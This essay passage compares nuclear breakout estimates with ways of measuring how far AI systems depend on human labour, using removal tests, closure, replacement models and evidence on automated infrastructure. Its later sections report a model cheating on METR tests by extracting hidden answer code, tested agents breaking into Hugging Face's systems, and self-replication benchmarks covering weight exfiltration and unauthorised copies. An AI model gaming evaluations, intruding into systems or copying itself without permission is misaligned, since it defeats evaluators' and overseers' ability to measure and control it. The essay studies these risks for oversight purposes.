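Suppose a country has centrifuges that can do 5,000 separative work units a year. One significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235, the amount in about 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90%.

| Starting material | Work required (units) | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.7%) | about 5,400 | 13 months |
| Uranium at 20% | about 260 | 19 days |
| Uranium at 60% | about 60 | 4–5 days |

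The work required depends on how much uranium-235 the plant leaves in its waste, so other analysts' figures will differ somewhat. Regardless, a country that has enriched uranium to 20% has done more than nine-tenths of the work needed to reach 90%.

In 2012, Israel's red line for Iran was a stockpile of 240 kg of uranium enriched to 20%, because that amount would have put Iran about one to two months from a significant quantity with the centrifuges it had then.

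The estimate covers only the time to make the uranium, not the rest of the bomb or a means of delivering it. It also assumes that the country breaks its commitments openly, using publicly known plants. Levite and Dalton expect a secret effort to take longer. They also point out that no international body has a mandate to assess work on warheads or missiles, and that assessments concentrate on uranium and plutonium partly for this reason and partly because these are easier to count.

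### Iran without inspectors

Before June 2025, IAEA inspectors visited Iranian nuclear sites almost daily, and they estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. That contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said the uranium could be enough for as many as ten bombs, but that this did not mean Iran had one.

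Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites that month, and the two countries went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (The Business Times, 2026) describes a report of 13 November 2026 in which Grossi wrote that the agency had lost "continuity of knowledge" of the enriched uranium more than a year earlier. Continuity of knowledge is the unbroken record that inspectors keep through visits, seals and cameras. Once it breaks, they have to find and measure everything again.

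The inspectors had visited the Bushehr nuclear power plant twice in the previous three months, but had no information on the status of Iran's other declared facilities. They could not locate the 440.9 kg or another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium. They also did not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan or whether it held nuclear material, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* (2026). They had planned to inspect the plant on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began.

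The agency has used commercial satellite images as a substitute. In February 2026 it reported regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran stored enriched uranium, and activity at two bombed enrichment sites, but could not confirm the purpose of either. In October Grossi said there were no signs that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild its damaged sites, according to the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026). Many people believe the uranium is still near Isfahan, but nobody has been able to check.

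Nobody outside Iran can therefore work out a reliable breakout time. If the 60% uranium is usable and Iran has a hidden plant a tenth the size of the one in the example, it would need about six weeks for its first significant quantity. If no working centrifuges remain, it would first have to build some. Both answers come from the same formula with different values of C, and only inspectors could supply the real value.

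Grossi concluded that the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material from peaceful uses. The agency lacked evidence of where the uranium was, so he would have concluded the same whether it was buried under rubble or in a secret workshop. In 1999, the CIA similarly told President Clinton that it could no longer rule out an Iranian bomb. It had no new intelligence, but it had reconsidered how much it mattered that it could not verify whether Iran had bought material from the former Soviet Union.

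Iran refuses inspections, accusing the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for attacks. It says inspections of the damaged sites cannot resume until the war has ended permanently. On 19 November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused it of "stonewalling", as Murphy reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). Whether or not Iran is stonewalling, countries that expect an attack if inspectors find something have less reason to let them in. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (Brewer, 2026) describes nuclear latency as a possible deterrent but lists preventive attack among its risks.

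### Where the threshold lies

The dispute over where to draw the line with Iran is older than the bombing. In 2012 President Obama's red line was an Iranian nuclear weapon, while Prime Minister Netanyahu's was the capability to make one. *Iran and the Nuclear Threshold* (Hymans and Gratias, 2013) argued that Netanyahu's position treats a significant quantity of nuclear material as almost equivalent to a bomb, because it assumes that Iran could skip testing. Obama's position assumes that Iran would test before relying on a bomb.

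Hymans and Gratias thought the test was the better marker. A successful test gives outsiders hard data, whereas estimates of secret stockpiles require guesswork. American agencies had a poor record with such estimates, and had greatly overestimated Iraq's programme before the 2003 war. American officials also believed from the early 1990s that North Korea had one or two bombs, but its first test, in 2006, fizzled. Having the material does not guarantee that a country can make a working bomb or will choose to, and Japan had thousands of significant quantities of nuclear material but no bomb.

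They also thought history made a test likely. Of ten countries that had acquired nuclear weapons, they counted only Israel as having put them into service without testing first. Unlike Iran, Israel had a friendly superpower willing to keep its secret, no nuclear rival in the region, and institutions able to enforce silence. Iran also tested often, with 35 flights of its medium-range missiles and space rockets between 1998 and 2012 by their count. They concluded that the world should take the absence of an Iranian nuclear test as evidence that Iran had no bomb.

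Hymans and Gratias's count depends on the Vela flash. They accept circumstantial evidence that South Africa tested a bomb in 1979, so they class it as a country that tested first. If the satellite recorded a meteoroid, South Africa becomes a second country that skipped the test. If it recorded a bomb, governments failed to agree that a test had taken place. Hymans and Gratias respond that South Africa's situation in the 1980s resembled Israel's much more than Iran's, and that a newer global network of sensors makes a secret full-scale test almost impossible. They concede that a country might still hide an extremely small test, but think it would prove much less. They were also confident that American intelligence would see Iran preparing a test, but India's success in hiding its preparations in 1998 is a reason to doubt that.

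Levite and Dalton's essay offers a reply, using some of the same history to show how loosely tests and weapons are connected. India tested in 1974 but probably did not begin making a stockpile of weapons or their components until the 1980s or early 1990s. South Africa gave up its test site under pressure but still built bombs. Brazil dug two test shafts but never used them or built a weapon. Pakistan in the early 1990s reportedly kept its bomb cores, warheads and missiles apart, which left it hours or days from a usable weapon. In Levite and Dalton's view, a state that has made the cores and components has arguably passed the threshold, whether or not it tests.

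They are almost as critical of breakout time, which they think can be very misleading when analysts consider only uranium. They would also look at warhead design, delivery, military preparations and political strategy. This gives a fuller picture but requires more judgement, and they concede that well-informed experts acting in good faith could disagree. Lebovic, in *Red Lines and Green Lights* (2016), likewise thought that early efforts to stop an Iranian bomb focused too much on setting a red line.

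The two sides are partly answering different questions. Hymans and Gratias have the better case on whether a country has a bomb that works. Pakistan's leaders were unsure whether theirs worked until the tests of 1998, and former president Pervez Musharraf said the bomb was not operational until about a year later. But a government that wants to prevent a bomb cannot wait for a test, because by then prevention has failed. Israel and the United States attacked Iran in 2025 although it had not tested a bomb.

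### What carries over to AI

Analysts will probably have to infer from inputs whether AI systems still depend on humans. They could count robots, chip factories and maintenance staff, much as nuclear analysts estimate kilograms of uranium. Judging by the nuclear record, such estimates can be badly wrong in either direction, especially when someone gains from the error. Hymans and Gratias believe North Korea bluffed two American administrations for years because the administrations relied on estimates of its plutonium. An AI company might likewise exaggerate its automation to impress investors, or play it down to avoid regulation.

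As with nuclear weapons, observers would disagree about where to draw the line. Power stations that robots could run alone, but where people still work, would resemble Pakistan's separated bomb parts. Some observers would say that AI no longer needed people there, and others would say that it did until the people had left. The owners might not know whether they still needed the workers. Pakistan's scientists needed a test to be confident in their design, and the equivalent for an automated industry would be a removal test, in which the workers leave and the owners see how far output falls.

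Nuclear analysts have a great advantage because physicists understand what a bomb requires, which is why the IAEA could settle on 8 kg and 25 kg. Nobody has built a self-sufficient AI population, so a list of what it needs could easily omit something essential. Physics also provides no obvious value at which a falling minimum human count, the smallest number of people who could keep AI systems going, becomes dangerous.

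Nuclear weapons also require a few unusual materials that countries can make only in specialised plants. AI needs copper, motors, lubricants and thousands of other ordinary goods that every economy uses, so inspectors could not watch them all. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent to enriched uranium because so few companies can make them. However, inspectors who counted chips would learn how much AI there was but very little about whether humans still maintained its power supply.

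Finally, a country has to decide to build a bomb. The decision involves orders, budgets and people who might reveal it, and other governments can try to change the leaders' minds. AI might stop depending on humans without any such decision, because thousands of companies could each automate their own part for their own reasons. The closest nuclear parallel is latency in Levite and Dalton's narrow sense, where a capability accumulates without anyone intending it. Even with that kind of latency, Japan would not have a bomb until its leaders chose to build one. AI systems could become self-sufficient as soon as the last indispensable human job was automated, even if the company that automated it didn't know it was the last.

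## How independence from human labour can be measured

Nuclear analysts could count kilograms of uranium, even when they disagreed about what the total meant. Nobody has settled on a comparable quantity for AI's dependence on humans. Analysts could estimate how much output would be lost if all the people left, how many people AI systems could not do without, what share of its own inputs an industry can make, or how long its machines would keep running unattended. The same industry can look nearly independent by one measure and completely dependent by another.

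### The removal test

Cotra defined full automation of AI research using a removal test, which measures how far output falls when the workers leave. By her definition, the leading AI company has fully automated its research if firing all its technical staff would slow its progress on the relevant benchmarks by less than 25%. She calls the 25% arbitrary, and in Planned Obsolescence she has since described three milestones that do not require such a number.

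A sector reaches adequacy when its machines could still produce something, however little, without any people. It reaches parity when losing the AI would reduce output more than losing the people would. It reaches supremacy when removing the people would raise output. Chess has already reached supremacy, because someone who wants to win as many games as possible per dollar should let the computer play alone.

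If machines do 90% of the work, removing the people would reduce output by 10% only if people and machines worked side by side without helping each other. In most sectors each makes the other more productive, so the loss from removing the people overlaps with the loss from removing the machines. In farming, removing the people would end all production, and Cotra thinks yields would probably also fall by well over 90% if farmers gave up their machines. The table uses illustrative numbers to show how the two losses can add up to more or less than 100%, with output from people and machines together always set at 100.

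| Sector | Output of people alone | Output of machines alone | Loss without people | Loss without machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm today | 5 | 0 | 100% | 95% |
| Farm with crude robots | 5 | 3 | 97% | 95% |
| Farm with better robots | 5 | 40 | 60% | 95% |
| Two teams that never help each other | 50 | 50 | 50% | 50% |
| Office where either could do most of the work | 80 | 80 | 20% | 20% |

The farm with crude robots has reached adequacy, and the farm with better robots has reached parity. Parity requires only that the machines alone would produce more than the people alone, which on this farm means just over 5% of normal output. Where people can do very little unaided, parity may therefore come soon after adequacy. Chip-making would be the extreme case, since nobody can print an advanced chip by hand. But Cotra defines parity by removing only the AI, so an analyst has to decide whether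 a lithography machine is part of the AI or a tool that people would keep. If people keep their tools, parity comes much later.

The boundaries of the sector also affect the result. Suppose power stations and parts factories could each maintain half their normal output without staff, as long as the other supplied everything they needed. If only the power station workers left, power output would fall by half. If the workers in both sectors left, each sector would also receive only half its usual supplies and have to cut output again. That would halve the other's supplies again, and the output of both could shrink towards nothing.

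The main difficulty is that nobody has a reason to run the test when its result would first change. Cotra thinks AI research has probably not reached adequacy, because teams of AI agents would get stuck and progress would stop within weeks, though she would not be totally shocked to learn that it had. Tens of thousands of agents writing huge amounts of bad code might advance the field a little over several years, but no company would hand its research over to them to find out.

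Her best guess is that AI research reaches adequacy in the next couple of years, parity about two years later, and supremacy within another year. She expects AI production, meaning chips, chip factories, power plants and everything else they depend on, to follow as companies deploy the AI and build enough robots. These forecasts are not based on measurements.

### The minimum human count

A removal loss of 100% could mean that ten million people are indispensable or that only ten are. The minimum human count distinguishes these cases. Cotra guessed that the count today is in the tens of millions, but she offered no calculation. In her conversation with Lee, she also asked the reverse, how many people could die today without affecting the AIs.

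Employment figures can't be used to answer that question. They can be higher than the minimum number of people needed, because some staff do work that could wait. A data centre with 50 staff, for example, might run for a while with 10. The figures can also be too low. Engineers in a chip factory need food, so if no one else were left, the minimum would have to include farmers and the people who supply them. A headcount also does not measure skill. AI could replace a thousand people who follow instructions through an earpiece far more easily than a thousand experienced chip engineers.

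A factory can need more people even as its output per person rises, including a factory that its owners call "unmanned". Freitas and Zachary (1981) described several of these factories from the 1970s and around 1980. A Japanese government study had planned one in which a crew of 10, working around the clock, would replace about 750 workers. The robot maker Fujitsu Fanuc was opening a plant near Lake Yamanaka where robots would build other robots. It expected to produce about $70 million worth of equipment in the first year with 100 supervisors, and $300 million a year after five years with 200 people. The number of people would have doubled, while output per person would have risen from $0.7 million to $1.5 million.

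The minimum human count could likewise rise while each AI system needed less human labour, because there were more AI systems. Anyone tracking it would need both the total and the number of people per unit of computing power. The ratio would measure progress towards independence, while the total matters more for whether people could stop AI by refusing to work.

Lee doubted that the count of human bodies AI needs would settle at a low number. If AI needed only a thousand, he argued, it could manage with poor humanoid robots that broke down once a week, by constantly repairing or replacing them. He expected the count to stay in the millions for a long time and then fall quickly to zero. Cotra was imagining millions of robots, with a few thousand people doing the remaining tasks. Lee's point about far-flung jobs, such as the one at the mine in Chile, is a reason to doubt that a few thousand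 people would be enough in today's economy, but it is weaker for an AI population that could build near its mines and power plants.

### Closure

In the summer of 1980, a NASA study group worked out what a factory on the Moon would need to run without people, since sending workers there would be dangerous and expensive. Freitas and Gilbreath's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) describes the design. A rocket would deliver a 100-ton "seed" with robots to mine the soil, a chemical plant, workshops and an assembly line. The seed would then make about 100 tons of its own components each year, enough to copy itself.

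The study's central concept was closure, the share of a productive system's own inputs that the system can make for itself. A system with complete closure makes all its own materials and parts and can carry out every step of assembly. The mathematician John von Neumann had earlier imagined a machine that built copies of itself while living in a "sea" of spare parts, which supplied everything difficult to make. The NASA team pointed out that reproduction would be very easy for a robot that only had to insert a fuse into another, finished robot. A closure figure is therefore of little use unless the analyst states what the surroundings supply. Robots that assembled servers from delivered chips would be close to the fuse example.

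Freitas and Zachary, who took part in the study, divided closure into matter, energy and information. They noted that the lunar factory could copy itself physically while people on Earth operated it by remote control. Such a factory could have complete closure in matter and energy and still shut down when its operators stopped sending instructions. Closure measures dependence on humans only if the inputs counted include human labour, both physical and mental.

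The team also asked whether a system can make all its parts (qualitative closure), enough of each part (quantitative closure), and each part fast enough (throughput closure). A factory that can make every component of a transformer may still fail if it makes one transformer a year but needs to replace two.

Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had concluded that 90–96% closure was attainable in particular cases. The team called the rest "vitamin parts", small things that are hard to make, such as microelectronics and ball bearings. The last few percent cost so much because a system needs some scarce materials in small amounts. The team measured this with an extraction ratio, the kilograms of lunar soil that a factory must process to get enough of an element for one kilogram of product. If O is the element's share of the product, I its share of the soil, and E the fraction that the chemical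 plant recovers, the ratio is

R = O ÷ (E × I)

The table applies the formula to an imaginary machine made of three metals. The soil figures and the 93% recovery rate come from the study.

| Element | Share of the machine | Share of lunar soil | Soil needed per kg of machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 90% | 13.2% | 7.3 kg |
| Aluminium | 9% | 6.8% | 1.4 kg |
| Copper | 1% | 0.00144% | about 750 kg |

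The plant can extract all three metals from the same soil, so 7.3 kg of soil is enough for 99% closure. The remaining 1% requires about 100 times as much. The team's own estimates also rose steeply near complete closure. Three different lists of materials each reached more than 90% closure with 2 to 14 kg of soil per kilogram, but complete closure took 45 kg for a factory designed around 18 elements and 2,984 kg for one that used 84 elements in roughly the proportions of American industry. The team concluded that it might be cheaper to settle for 90–95% and import the rest.

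Importing what a system cannot make for itself becomes harder as the system grows. Freitas and Zachary calculated that a growing lunar factory could produce about a million tons a year after ten years. If the imported share stayed at 5%, the factory would need 50,000 tons a year from Earth, or 500 times the weight of the original seed.

Electronics are the usual obstacle to full closure. *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (2016) describes nearly full closure as vastly easier to reach, because making computer chips takes heavy, advanced equipment that would use up much of the industry's resources. In *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?* (2016), Ellery judged it totally infeasible to include a modern chip foundry, with its 30 or so physical and chemical processes, in a self-replicating system. He considered vacuum tubes and electromagnetic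 relays for his lunar machine's computers instead. He also described the RepRap, a 3D printer that can print its own plastic parts but not its metal rods, motors, sensors or electronics.

*Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) also recommends simple machines made from common rock minerals, because they make closure easier. AI systems cannot be simplified this way with current technology, because they run on the most complicated parts in the whole chain. Cotra speculates that AI might eventually run inside microscopic machines made from abundant elements such as carbon and oxygen. Such machines would remove the obstacle, but nobody knows how to build them.

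Nobody knows how large a closed system has to be. Each part needs machines to make it, and those machines contain parts of their own. Suppose a factory starts with 1,000 kinds of part, and making each kind requires on average r new kinds. The full list then has 1,000 ÷ (1 − r) entries, which is 2,000 if r is 0.5, 10,000 if r is 0.9, and 100,000 if r is 0.99. If r is 1 or more, the list never ends. The list does end for the world economy, which includes people, because its existing machines and workers make all its new machines. In 1981 Freitas and Zachary wrote that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy was unknown. *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication* (2022) explains part of the difficulty, which is that a more complex system can generally handle simpler raw materials but also has more of itself to copy.

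Closure is useful because an analyst can estimate it one component at a time, without removing any workers. However, the result depends on whether parts are counted by weight, number, price or hours of labour. A system could make 99% of its parts by weight and still make none of its chips. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) argues that AI's dependence on resources under human control is neither binary nor permanent and can decline as industrial closure rises. Higher closure does reduce the number of things that people could withhold, but if they withheld all of them, a system that lacked even one essential part would still stop eventually.

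*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) applies a related idea to software, with separate criteria for maintenance and expansion. The maintenance criterion concerns whether an AI agent keeps working as the tools and websites it uses change. It could show that an AI no longer needs programmers to maintain it, but not whether it still needs people to replace its servers. The experiments used synthetic data, so they do not measure how close real systems are to meeting the criteria.

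### Survival time

Survival time is how long AI systems would keep running if people stopped all work at once. It measures how long a refusal to work would take to have an effect. AI Impacts' argument about human extinction implies that this time is finite today.

How long a population of AI systems would survive without human labour depends on where it runs and what counts as survival. A data centre on an ordinary grid might lose power within days or weeks, once power stations ran out of fuel or a fault went unrepaired. A building with its own solar panels and batteries could run for years, with fewer working chips each year. The first outage might come after an hour, while the last copy might run for decades. Someone planning a strike would care about the first outage, and someone worried about human extinction would care about the last copy.

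A site can also survive for a long time on stored spare parts. If 10% of its equipment fails each year and it has spares for 20%, robots that can install the spares will keep it at full strength for two years. During that time, it would look like a site that could make its own replacements.

### A model of replacement

The difference between using up spares and making new equipment can be put into a simple model. Let K be the stock of working equipment, d the share of it that fails each year, and p the amount of new equipment that the system makes each year without human help, as a share of the stock. If people are gone, the stock changes at the rate

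dK/dt = (p − d)K

The stock shrinks if p is less than d and grows if p is greater. The time to halve or double is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, divided by the difference between p and d. The table's numbers are illustrative. It assumes that d is 10% a year, but real failure rates vary widely between components.

| p (made without people) | Change per year | Result | Stock after 10 years |
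|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −10% | halves in about 7 years | 37% |
| 4% | −6% | halves in about 12 years | 55% |
| 9% | −1% | halves in about 69 years | 90% |
| 10% | 0% | stays the same | 100% |
| 12% | +2% | doubles in about 35 years | 122% |

The three levels of independence correspond to values of p. A system that can only operate its equipment has a p of 0, one that can fully repair itself has a p equal to d, and one that can expand has a p above d. Survival time rises steeply as p approaches d and becomes unlimited when p equals d.

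Adequacy requires only that p is above 0, so an industry can reach adequacy and still be shrinking. Suppose that people and machines together make new equipment equal to 30% of the stock each year, of which 10% replaces failures and 20% is growth. If the machines alone could make only a tenth as much, the removal loss would be 90%, p would be 3%, and the stock would halve in about ten years. To keep the stock steady without people, the machines would have to produce at least a third of normal output, which means a removal loss of no more than 67%.

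The largest removal loss compatible with independence is smaller for an industry that grows more slowly. If it normally makes only 12% a year, the machines alone would have to produce five-sixths of normal output, so the removal loss could be no more than 17%. A removal loss of 50% would therefore mean independence in the fast-growing industry and slow decline in the other. Cotra's 25% threshold, which she applied to research, has no special meaning here.

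It would be hard to tell from a short trial which side of the threshold an industry was on. After a month without people, a system with a p of 9% would have 99.9% of the equipment it started with, and one with a p of 11% would have 100.1%. Random variation in failures could easily hide such a small difference.

The model also leaves out changes in failure rates. These rates would probably change if people left, since small faults that a technician notices early can destroy a machine later. The model treats p as fixed, but AI systems might learn. A population that made nothing for seven years and then reached a p of 12% would lose half its equipment but recover after another 35 years. And p might collapse if the stock became very small, because a few surviving factories could not make everything they need.

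*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models repeated shocks instead of steady wear. In this model, AI populations may or may not be able to restore themselves after a shock without human help. Those that depend entirely on people cannot eliminate people without endangering their own survival, as AI Impacts also argued. Those that can restore themselves, and that grow fast enough relative to the human population, almost surely grow without limit. Shocks also change what a safe margin would be. An AI population with a p of 12% might still fail if one solar storm destroyed most of its transformers and no transformer factory survived.

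### The scarcest input

In practice p depends on many capabilities, because new equipment needs many inputs. For each input, one can divide the amount the system can produce in a year without people by the amount needed to replace the whole stock of equipment. If every input is indispensable, p is the lowest of these ratios.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that machines alone could make enough robots each year to replace 40% of the stock, enough chips to replace 30%, and enough transformers to replace 25%. But people still have to dig the quartz for the chips, so the figure for quartz is 0, and p is therefore 0 too. The four inputs would average about 24%, above the failure rate of 10%, but the equipment would still halve in seven years once any stored quartz ran out. Likewise, p can be 0 for a chain of 100 indispensable steps even if 99 of them run without people.

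This is the formal version of Lee's point about the 1% of a job that still needs a person, and it is why a weighted average of automation across the economy would be a poor measure of independence. Chojecki's index avoids part of this problem by combining its ten scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies scores instead of adding them, so a zero on any one makes the whole index zero. But the index measures abilities, so it could be high even if a necessary mine were missing.

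The argument depends on which steps are indispensable. As Cotra remarks, AI might find a creative way around a missing link. For example, AI systems might find a substitute for quartz, recycle old chips, or live off a stockpile while they learned to mine. An analyst who lists the steps of today's supply chain will include some that AI could skip, and so may overestimate how dependent AI is. The analyst could just as easily underestimate it, because people may do essential work that isn't on the list.

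When the scarcest input changes, p can jump. If robots took over the quartz mine and could supply enough quartz to replace 35% of the equipment each year, transformers would become the scarcest input and p would rise from 0 to 25%. Without people, the amount of equipment would then double in less than five years instead of halving in seven.

### Why total output can stay the same

The model so far describes what would happen if people left. While they are still working, they make additional equipment, h, also measured as a share of the stock, so the growth rate is p + h − d. Suppose an industry's customers want it to grow by 20% a year. If 10% of its equipment fails each year, it has to make new equipment equal to 30% of the stock, and its owners use whatever mixture of machines and people is cheapest.

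| Made without people (p) | Made with human help (h) | Total made | Growth with people at work | Growth if people left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 26% | 30% | +20% | −6% |
| 10% | 20% | 30% | +20% | 0% |
| 12% | 18% | 30% | +20% | +2% |

As p passes d, total production and the growth rate do not change. Human-assisted production falls by the same amount for each point of p, including at 10%. Only the last column crosses zero, and it describes a hypothetical situation. Company accounts and production statistics would record only the other columns, which is one reason the change could go unnoticed.

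The same holds for the jump caused by the quartz mine. If its owner replaced the last crew with robots that dug at the same speed, the mine would ship as much quartz as before.

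## Signs that AI can run and repair existing infrastructure

Production figures would look the same before and after AI stopped needing people, so an observer has to find out whether people or AI do the work. Companies and testers have published some results on AI running and repairing equipment.

### Long tasks without help

If AI were running a data centre alone, its agents (AI models that use a computer and act over many steps) would go for long periods without anyone correcting them. The best-known measure related to this is METR's time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long human experts take, at which it succeeds half the time. The best models of early 2025 had a 50% time horizon of about 110 minutes, and the figure had doubled roughly every seven months since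 2019.

To find the horizon, METR fits an S-shaped curve to each agent's successes and failures, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. If t is the length of a task and h is the 50% horizon, the probability of success is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose that b is 1 and h is 16 hours. The agent then completes 80% of four-hour tasks and 99% of ten-minute tasks. If its job were a continuous series of ten-minute tasks, it would still fail once or twice a day. That might be acceptable for writing software, but not for running a power station.

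The 16 hours measure how long the task would take a person, not how long an agent can be left alone. An agent may finish the task much faster or much more slowly.

METR warned that time horizon estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it used until this autumn. After METR (2026) enlarged its set in January, only 31 of the 228 tasks took a person eight hours or more. A model's horizon is the task length at which it fails half the time, so testers need tasks that it often fails. If it solves most of the longest ones, the fitted success curve crosses 50% beyond the data, and the estimate depends on a few tasks and on the shape of curve the analyst chose. In March METR reported that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, while earlier models' horizons changed less.

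Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks and questioned the time-horizon scale. Tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Agents can also cheat on tests. In June 2026, METR found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's cheating. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published summary. Outsiders can therefore measure the newest models before release only on terms the developers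 accept.

In November 2026 METR published a new version of its time horizon measurements, with much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) says that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing a report in The Information, says that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. The models did worse on tasks whose answers could not be checked automatically. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) says that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

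OpenAI's figures from its own research work bear more directly on who runs the machines. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own in October 2026, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, the long computations that produce a new model, so about a fifth of that work still needed a person. They succeeded only 35% of the time at launching those runs and 25% at writing the software that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* points out that even work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take substantial correction.

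In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that METR-style charts badly overstate what AI can do in real work, and that the gap is growing. He seems right about what AI can do now. But OpenAI's success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, so the figures give little reason to expect the need for supervision to stay the same.

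AI is much further behind at physical work. METR noted in January 2026 that horizons differ between fields by orders of magnitude, and put the horizon of Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a 2025 model, at about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. Newer models may do better. But a technician's work is more like making coffee than writing software, so a week-long horizon on METR's chart is almost no evidence that a model can do it.

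### Cooling and electricity

AI already controls some of the equipment that keeps data centres running. In 2016 Google began using machine learning from its subsidiary DeepMind to recommend settings for its cooling systems, and staff decided whether to apply them. In 2018 it let the AI apply the settings itself at several sites. Every five minutes the system read thousands of sensors, predicted how different settings would affect energy use, and chose one that met its safety limits. Google reported average energy savings of about 30%.

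Staff could take back control from the AI at any time, and the system returned to ordinary automatic rules if something looked unsafe. How often either happened would show how much the AI still relied on people, but only Google has that record. The AI could change a pump's speed but could not replace a pump.

Observers can mistake ordinary automation for AI independence, particularly on electricity grids. For decades, software has adjusted the output of power stations every few seconds to match demand. People in control rooms handle what the software cannot, and North American reliability rules require certified human operators on duty around the clock. Grid companies use machine learning to forecast demand and wind, but no large grid is publicly known to run without human operators.

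An AI that ran a grid for a year without a blackout would not have shown that it could restart the grid after one. When Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025, engineers took about 16 hours to restore the Spanish grid, using hydroelectric stations and connections to France and Morocco to bring back one area after another. Such blackouts are so rare that an AI might run a grid unattended for years without having to recover from one.

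### Copying itself to other computers

AI that could copy itself to new computers and keep running there would need less help from the people who normally install it. In April 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which tests whether a model can obtain money and computing power, copy out the file of numbers it consists of, install the copy on another computer, and keep it running. Models at the time could rent cloud computers and copy the file past simple security, but they had trouble passing the identity checks that companies run on new customers and setting up copies that would last.

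In December 2025 the institute reported that the best models' success rate on its self-replication tests had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years. The tests used simplified, controlled settings, and the institute judged that models were unlikely to replicate themselves in the real world. That judgement is now a year old, and in July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At least one obstacle, real-world security, is therefore weaker than it looked. To make a lasting copy of itself, a model would still need to do more than break into a computer.

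A cloud provider might be the first to notice a real case of an AI copy running without permission, perhaps through an account with no identifiable customer or a server doing work its owner had not ordered. This would be serious because it would show that AI no longer needed the permission of particular humans. The copy would still depend on the same technicians and power stations as every other program on that computer, though many people would probably take its discovery as proof that AI no longer needed humans.

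### How often AI chips fail

The failure rate of AI chips determines how much repair work there is to automate. In 2024, Meta published unusually detailed figures about training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs. Over 54 days, unexpected faults interrupted training 419 times, about once every three hours. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of the interruptions and GPU memory faults caused 72.

If each of those 220 faults had permanently disabled a GPU, Meta would have lost 1.3% of the GPUs it was using in 54 days, or about 9% a year. The true rate of permanent failure was probably lower, since a restart clears some faults. A site with 100,000 GPUs and a 9% annual failure rate would have to replace about 25 every day.

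Google's engineers reported in 2024 that about 0.08% of the machines holding its own AI chips failed on an average day. That adds up to 29% a year, three times the figure derived from Meta's data. Much of the gap may come from what each company counted, because a machine contains several chips and other parts that can fail, and a failure may be temporary. Calculating how long a site would last without repairs, as in the replacement model, requires knowing how many faults required a new part, and companies seldom publish that.

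Meta also reported that people had to intervene significantly only three times in the 54 days. This does not show that the data centre could repair itself, because the software only detected faults and restarted the training from a saved copy. Technicians still had to deal with the broken hardware.

If AI were repairing a site without human help, the maintenance records would show failed parts being replaced on days when, according to the door log, nobody entered the room. Only the operator has both the maintenance records and the door log.

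### A data centre that nobody could enter

Microsoft has tried running servers without maintenance. In June 2018 it sank a sealed steel cylinder, filled with dry nitrogen and containing 864 servers, to the seabed about 36 metres down off the Orkney Islands in Scotland. Nobody could reach a server that failed, so the rest had to run without it. Microsoft raised the cylinder two years later and reported that its servers had failed at one-eighth the rate of a comparison group on land.

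The team suspected that the nitrogen helped because it corrodes metal less than oxygen does, and that the absence of people helped because nobody bumped into anything. This is limited evidence against the idea that equipment would fail faster if technicians left, since the servers were not modern AI hardware, which runs hotter and has more delicate cabling.

For two years the cylinder would have passed almost any test of unattended operation, but it still depended heavily on people. They ran the grid that powered it and managed its software from land, and it could not make its own replacement parts. A company could make a data centre on land look autonomous in the same way, by installing more servers than it needed and keeping people out. In 2024 Microsoft confirmed that it was not building any more underwater data centres.

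### Meta's robot technicians

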